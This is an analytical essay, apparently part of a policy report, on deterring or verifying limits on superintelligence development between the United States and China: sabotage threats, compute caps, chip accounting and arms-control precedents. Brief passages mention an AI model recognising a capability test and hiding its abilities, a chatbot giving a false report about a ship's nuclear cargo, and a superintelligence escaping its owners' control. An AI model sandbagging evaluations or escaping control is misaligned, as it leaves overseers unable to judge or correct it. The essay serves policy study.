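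### Does sabotage cost enough to deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

Let $W$ be the value of winning, $\sigma$ the chance that sabotage stops the project, and $c$ whatever a sabotaged state loses beyond what it would have lost by stopping. Racing is then unattractive only if

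$$\sigma > \frac{W}{W + c}.$$

If $c$ is zero, as in the objection, sabotage deters only if it is certain to work. If $c$ is a tenth of $W$, it has to work 91% of the time, and if $c$ equals $W$, half the time is enough.

The objection is therefore strongest on the lower rungs, where a state whose training run is spoiled loses little more than if it had never started the run. It is weaker on the higher rungs, because a state that stops can still use its datacentres for business and defence, while a state whose datacentres are destroyed cannot. But the attacks that cause these larger losses are also the most likely to provoke retaliation.

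Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would help even against a state determined to race whatever the consequences, though they do not claim it would stop one. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose slower and safer methods if rivals threatened the riskiest ones most severely. If it protected its project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. This argument succeeds in showing that MAIM could delay superintelligence, and MAIM's defenders hope only for a delay of some years, until states can agree on something more stable. But it doesn't show that fear of sabotage would keep a determined state from building superintelligence.

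Retaliation is the more serious difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that sabotage can be deterred. America's 2018 nuclear posture left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile attack on American soil would be worse. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it doesn't depend on retaliation. The critics have the better argument here, because the victim can still threaten to retaliate even if the saboteur's threat doesn't depend on retaliation.

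### Would leaders believe that the lead is decisive?

A government will take such risks only if it expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it helpless. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why it might not expect this. In April 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, a small gap if progress stayed gradual. The state that was behind could steal the leader's models, and both sides could probably protect their nuclear forces.

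Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the plan adds that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. These replies show that a decisive lead is possible, and that possibility might be enough to frighten a rival. But they don't refute Fearon's argument that even a superintelligence could not quickly disarm a nuclear power.

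Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could lead a state to attack a rival's AGI programme. The newsletter Import AI summarised the result as a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who don't believe in powerful AI are less likely to start a war over it, so explaining what it could do may raise the risk. The problem is worse for MAIM, which can't work until leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it.

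Many states may not find the political will to stop a rival until very late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if the rival's AI were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. By then, most of the time for using the lower rungs of the escalation ladder may have passed.

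Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. The three estimates are personal judgments. The chance that MAIM holds both countries below superintelligence for decades must be lower.

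### One datacentre, three kinds of work

The discussion so far has assumed that a forbidden project has its own site. In practice, the same company may use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run agents for the armed forces and develop its next model. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and want states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a datacentre that only runs consumer services. Arnold is not optimistic that either country could make this distinction accurately and in time.

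Automated research is especially hard to identify from outside a datacentre because much of it consists of running many copies of a finished model, as does serving customers. Counting the copies would not be enough to tell the two apart. GenAI.mil is permitted, even though it reportedly runs over ten times as many agents as Hendrycks and colleagues imagined in a research effort dangerous enough to justify sabotage.

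The models are no easier to sort than the buildings, because their military and research skills tend to improve together. Abecassis adds that developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do and can extend its abilities after training. A navy that orders better software to defend its networks may therefore bring its supplier closer to the red line without anyone planning it.

The more a government stands to lose from an act of sabotage, the surer it must be that the target is a forbidden project. Suppose that sabotage always works, that the attacker loses $A$ through retaliation and lost trust, and that it would lose $M$ by failing to stop a real bid for superintelligence. The government should act once the chance that the project is forbidden exceeds $A/M$. If $M$ is 100, a covert cyberattack with a loss of 5 is worthwhile at any chance above 5%, even though up to 19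 in 20 such attacks might hit permitted work. A missile strike that risks nuclear war might carry a loss of 80, so the government would need to be 80% sure, and its spies may never find enough evidence for that. States would then use the weaker forms of sabotage too freely and might never use the ones that could stop a project.

Mistaken attacks would also hit military systems. A strike on a datacentre that helps to run an army's supply lines could look like the start of a war, even if the attacker said it was only trying to prevent superintelligence. The victim of a cyberattack would also struggle to tell whether the intruder wanted to slow a research project or blind military commanders.

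Armed forces have good reasons of their own to protect datacentres. In March 2026, during the war with the United States, Iran hit Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says the missiles knocked some American military capabilities offline. An army that relies on AI will want its computers dispersed, hidden and well defended. But MAIM requires a state to leave its most advanced AI projects exposed. A rival that saw new concrete over a datacentre could not tell whether it protected the army's software or a bid for superintelligence.

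States could reduce the confusion by keeping the three kinds of work in separate places. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised infrastructure as one way to support MAIM. The army could then harden its own datacentres and leave the research sites exposed. But companies could no longer move chips freely to whichever job needs them most, and a rival would still need a way to confirm that the military site wasn't doing research. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it could detect only through those inspections.

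### Threats in 2026

The threat moved from theory into the American policy debate in September 2026, when Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published "Superpowers and AGI", a report on what to do if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. Its options run from cyberattack and physical infiltration to missiles and bombs, which Stokes calls the most dangerous choice. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

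It makes sense to settle that question before a crisis. But as the press describes it, the proposal aims to stop China while the United States carries on, so it lacks the mutual part of MAIM. A threat deters only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. If Chinese leaders expected Washington to build a superintelligence anyway, complying would leave them to rely on American goodwill.

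The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers*, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. A state newspaper doesn't set policy, and public outrage is weak evidence of what Chinese planners are preparing in private, but the article shows how far Beijing's public language is from accepting such attacks as a normal part of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, but which became accepted only after the destruction of two cities and years of crises.

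Some of MAIM's critics would rather make a breakthrough less frightening than threaten to prevent it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against any AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack the rival's datacentres. The Rideout strategy includes no limits on the pace of AI, so it might prevent a war over superintelligence while still allowing superintelligence to be built.

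## Could rivals agree on a limit and check it?

A country can sabotage a rival's breakthrough or prepare to survive it, but either way it has to guess how close the breakthrough is. An agreed limit would replace some of that guessing with inspection. But it is hard to find a limit that rules out superintelligence, leaves armed forces enough AI that they would accept it, and can be verified by a suspicious rival.

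Negotiators could set the limit in at least four places:

| Limit on | Military AI it would permit | What inspectors would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Existing models and small specialised systems | Chips, electricity use, training records |
| Automated AI research | Nearly everything, though it would improve more slowly | Laboratory staff, records of what AI agents did |
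| Measured capabilities | Anything that scores below an agreed level | Tests of finished models |
| Particular uses, such as nuclear launch | Nearly everything, including a superintelligence that only gives advice | Published rules and procedures, and little else |

### The trouble with each limit

Training compute is the easiest to count, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a limit on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Training a drone's guidance software would probably take less than $10^{22}$ FLOP. Training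 a new general model for planning campaigns would probably take more than $10^{24}$, since DeepSeek's R1, now almost two years old, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$.

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without declaring them. Training a model with $10^{24}$ operations would take those chips about two years. After four more years of progress at the same rate, they could train an equally capable model in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms, although Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial and "normally a bad idea".

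A limit on automated research would target the real danger more directly and restrict armed forces less. They could keep their drones, planners and hacking tools, and even commission large new models, as long as people did the research. (The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose is a mild domestic version.) But such a limit would be very hard to check. Scher and colleagues would enforce their own research ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A laboratory that broke the limit by replacing researchers with AI agents would have fewer people who could be interviewed or report it.

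Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A dangerous model would therefore exist before anyone could test it, and it may recognise the test and hide what it can do. Armed forces would also object, because a fair test of a military hacking model would show the rival's testers how good it was.

Limits on use are the most popular kind in Congress. The Senate's draft defence bill would essentially ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Another Senate bill, S. 4113, contains a similar ban but also urges the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A foreign inspector could watch an officer turn a launch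 key, but could not tell whether the officer had merely followed the software's advice. Such a ban therefore depends mainly on each government's strong wish to keep control of its own nuclear weapons.

### What the proposals say about armed forces

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

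The statement does not mention armed forces, so it would leave them free to use any AI short of superintelligence, including weapons that choose their own targets. Its conditions for lifting the ban would also do little to reassure a rival. If scientists agreed that an American superintelligence would obey its owners, and Americans approved of building it, China would have as much to fear as before.

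In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar prohibition into a bill. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The first part of that definition covers AGI and arguably some models already on sale. By the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition required AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The change from "match" to "exceed" could determine whether an army that already runs general models has to switch them off.

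The summary says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence and does not mention the Pentagon. Some of the bill's other restrictions would affect military work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deceiving the enemy is an ordinary part of war, so a good military planning model would need to be able to suggest feints. The summary is less restrictive about hacking. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of capabilities such as "unauthorized cyberattacks", which suggests that a military could still authorise its own.

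The bill would also pause advanced AI development until that agency had written safety rules, and make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. It was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

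MIRI's draft would restrict armed forces most. It would bind governments as well as companies, and its suggested exceptions for larger training runs are for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Armed forces could keep using their existing models and adjust them with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training. For any new run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to report the training code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The Chinese inspector could therefore stop the US Navy from training a mid-sized model on recordings of Chinese submarines.

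The draft makes one concession to secrecy by allowing monitoring at sites that matter for national security to rely more on automated equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access. No government would sign without such a concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

### Counting chips

Verification would begin with the chips. About 90% of the most advanced processors come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and all the machines that print their finest details come from one Dutch company, ASML. Two or three firms dominate the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and follow it to its datacentre. Under MIRI's draft, each country would also have 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Taiwan could take part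 without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

Chip accounting is weakest for chips sold before it began and for those made by China's own growing industry. Scher and colleagues think spies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

A thousand H100s would have cost about $30 million in 2025, a trivial sum for a large military. They could complete a banned run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 12 days, or about 30 such runs in a year. If a country owned two million of these chips and inspectors accounted for 99.95% of them, a thousand would still be missing. That is far fewer than the leading companies use, so chip accounting might prevent a rival from secretly overtaking everyone but fail to enforce the cap.

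### Looking inside the datacentre

Inspectors at a declared site can compare serial numbers with the register to check that nobody has added or removed chips. This doesn't show them what the chips are doing, so MIRI's draft adds cameras, measurements of electricity use, heat and network traffic, and a record of each job. Inspectors could test these records by rerunning some of the jobs.

Inspectors can detect extensive falsification by rerunning even a small sample of the recorded work. Suppose the operator has disguised a banned training run by falsifying 300 entries in the record, and inspectors rerun 1% of all entries at random. They would miss every false entry with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. An operator who falsified only ten entries would escape detection 90% of the time, but could not hide much work that way.

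Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less communication between chips. The difference is becoming less clear because models now do much of their learning by attempting tasks and receiving a score, and these attempts look like ordinary use.

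The larger gap is that an operator can describe its work truthfully but too vaguely. A record might show that 10,000 copies of an approved model spent a week writing and testing software. That could be a bank replacing its payment system or a laboratory designing the next AI. To tell which, inspectors would have to read what the agents wrote, including the bank's secrets. On a military network, the secrets would be even more sensitive.

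In November 2025, Scher and colleagues argued for stopping before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research, because a later agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. An agreement signed now might already need those more intrusive controls on use.

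Older treaties were easier to verify than a limit on military AI would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that past verification relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons coming from each missile, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. No comparable instrument can measure an AI model's capabilities.

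Imperfect inspection can still work if cheating takes a long time. Suppose spies and inspectors together have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that needs a year has only a 7% chance of staying hidden until it succeeds, while one that needs three months has a 51% chance. Automated research would shorten such projects, so the same inspectors would become less effective as the stakes rose. The other parties would also need time to respond, by imposing sanctions or, as MIRI's draft ultimately allows, by disrupting the project.

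### Battleships

Rivals have agreed to limit weapons that are large and easy to count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted battleship fleets in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and the treaty listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap. It had no inspectors, but nobody can build a battleship in secret for long.

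The competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty allowed any number of them up to 10,000 tons each, so the navies built many just under that limit, and Japan built some that secretly exceeded it. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed to limit cruisers too, but in 1934 Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

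Like battleships, the largest AI datacentres are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, since satellites can see them. A cap on them would push competition elsewhere. A shift to drones and decoys would suit a limited race well, but a shift to better algorithms would soon make the cap ineffective. A cap that preserved America's present lead would also give China the same reason to leave that Japan had under the naval treaties' ratio.

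### Missiles and missile defence

The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each side used its own satellites to count them, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The two sides chose to limit launchers largely because satellites could see them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides added more. An American Minuteman III could carry three, and a Soviet SS-18 up to ten.

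Software improvements could do the same to a cap on chips. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, after five years a fixed number of chips could do the work of 243 times as many, compared with the factor of about ten that SALT's negotiators had to worry about.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year is a more encouraging precedent. It allowed each country only two small missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and so preserved the other side's ability to retaliate. Both countries kept improving their missiles, submarines, aircraft and tanks. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

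A limit on superintelligence would have the same purpose as the ABM Treaty, since it would forbid only the technology most likely to make a rival helpless. The Soviet Union violated that treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, but American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. If a banned AI project needed a building that size, verification would be fairly simple.

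### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that kept the treaty's official documents, yet it secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

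AI research has most of the features that allowed the Soviet programme to stay hidden. The same equipment serves peaceful and forbidden work, a private company can provide cover, and the product is easy to copy and hide. The Soviet programme also shows that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret for well over a decade in a country that punishes leaks severely. Interviews and whistleblowers may therefore be a weak check on a Chinese state project.

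The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, after concluding that they added little to its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union continued its own programme, and some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were lying. A ban that nobody can check may therefore fail even when one side complies.

AI hardware is easier to check than software, much as battleships were easier to check than biological weapons. An agreement made soon could still rely on checking hardware, because the most capable models need so much of it. Each gain in efficiency reduces the amount they need and makes a limit harder to check.

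### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. The statement includes no means of verification, and it permits AI everywhere else in nuclear forces, including the warning systems a president would rely on when deciding whether to launch. But it is the only limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

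When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points for the Chinese side but called the subject AI. "Super intelligence" is only Trump's name for AI, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean anyone is negotiating about superintelligence.

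The channel had no starting date, and the White House did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It could still help if an American chatbot again falsely reported that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear cargo, because someone could ask Beijing about the ship before the boarding party left. But a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

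In November 2026 the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. China's published account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence could refer to weapons, runaway superintelligence or chatbots. No written statement contains the military agreement, so neither government can point to a text if the other breaks it.

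The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement but commits armed forces to less. Neither summit produced a limit on training, research or capabilities. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacentres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition for AI supremacy. A rule about who approves an attack might not conflict with that competition, but a cap on chips would, because the United States would have to tell China how many chips it was allowed while trying to keep that number down.

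### Would armed forces give anything up?

Sceptics argue that states find it easy to ban weapons they don't much want, but armed forces badly want the capabilities that a serious AI treaty would forbid. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon wants every new model within a month. In hacking, where each gain in ability may give access to another network, a limit would require both sides to give up an advantage they may already be using.

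Earlier bans on new weapons partly support the sceptics. In 1995 governments banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But the ban let armies keep laser rangefinders and target designators, which were far more useful. Governments might accept a ban on AI that could overthrow its owners just as readily if it allowed all the AI that their generals want. The evidence from general models suggests that it would not, because the skills that make a model a better planner or hacker also make it a better AI researcher.

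Political leaders may want even more than their generals do. In September, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that his government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, Roll Call reported. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

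Rivals that don't trust each other very much could still agree to give up a weapon that may turn on its owner, because both also fear losing control. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the more a leader values winning alone, the surer that leader must be that the rival is holding back before doing the same. A leader who expects to control a superintelligence might need to be more than 50% sure, while 12% might be enough for one who thinks it would probably escape. Inspections that are far too weak for the first leader might satisfy the second. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections, provided both governments see and believe it.

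The argument works only for AI that its owner might lose control of. An ordinary targeting system that acts without human approval mainly endangers the enemy and bystanders, so a government has less reason to accept limits on it for its own safety. The same is true of a hacking model that obeys orders. Leaders have spoken of keeping AI under human control, but outsiders don't know how much risk they privately see. Xi's public statements are more cautious than Trump's, but China's leaders also have more to gain from a pause because they are behind.

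Even if two governments wanted a limit, they would need time to build a way to check it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that reliably report their own use even when a state tries to tamper with them. Fitting the technology to existing chips might take another one or two years. If work began in early 2027, the system would be ready between 2030 and 2034, which could be after AI has taken over AI research. Until then, verification would depend on people and cameras inside datacentres, including some that run military systems, and the September agreement does not yet provide for any visits.
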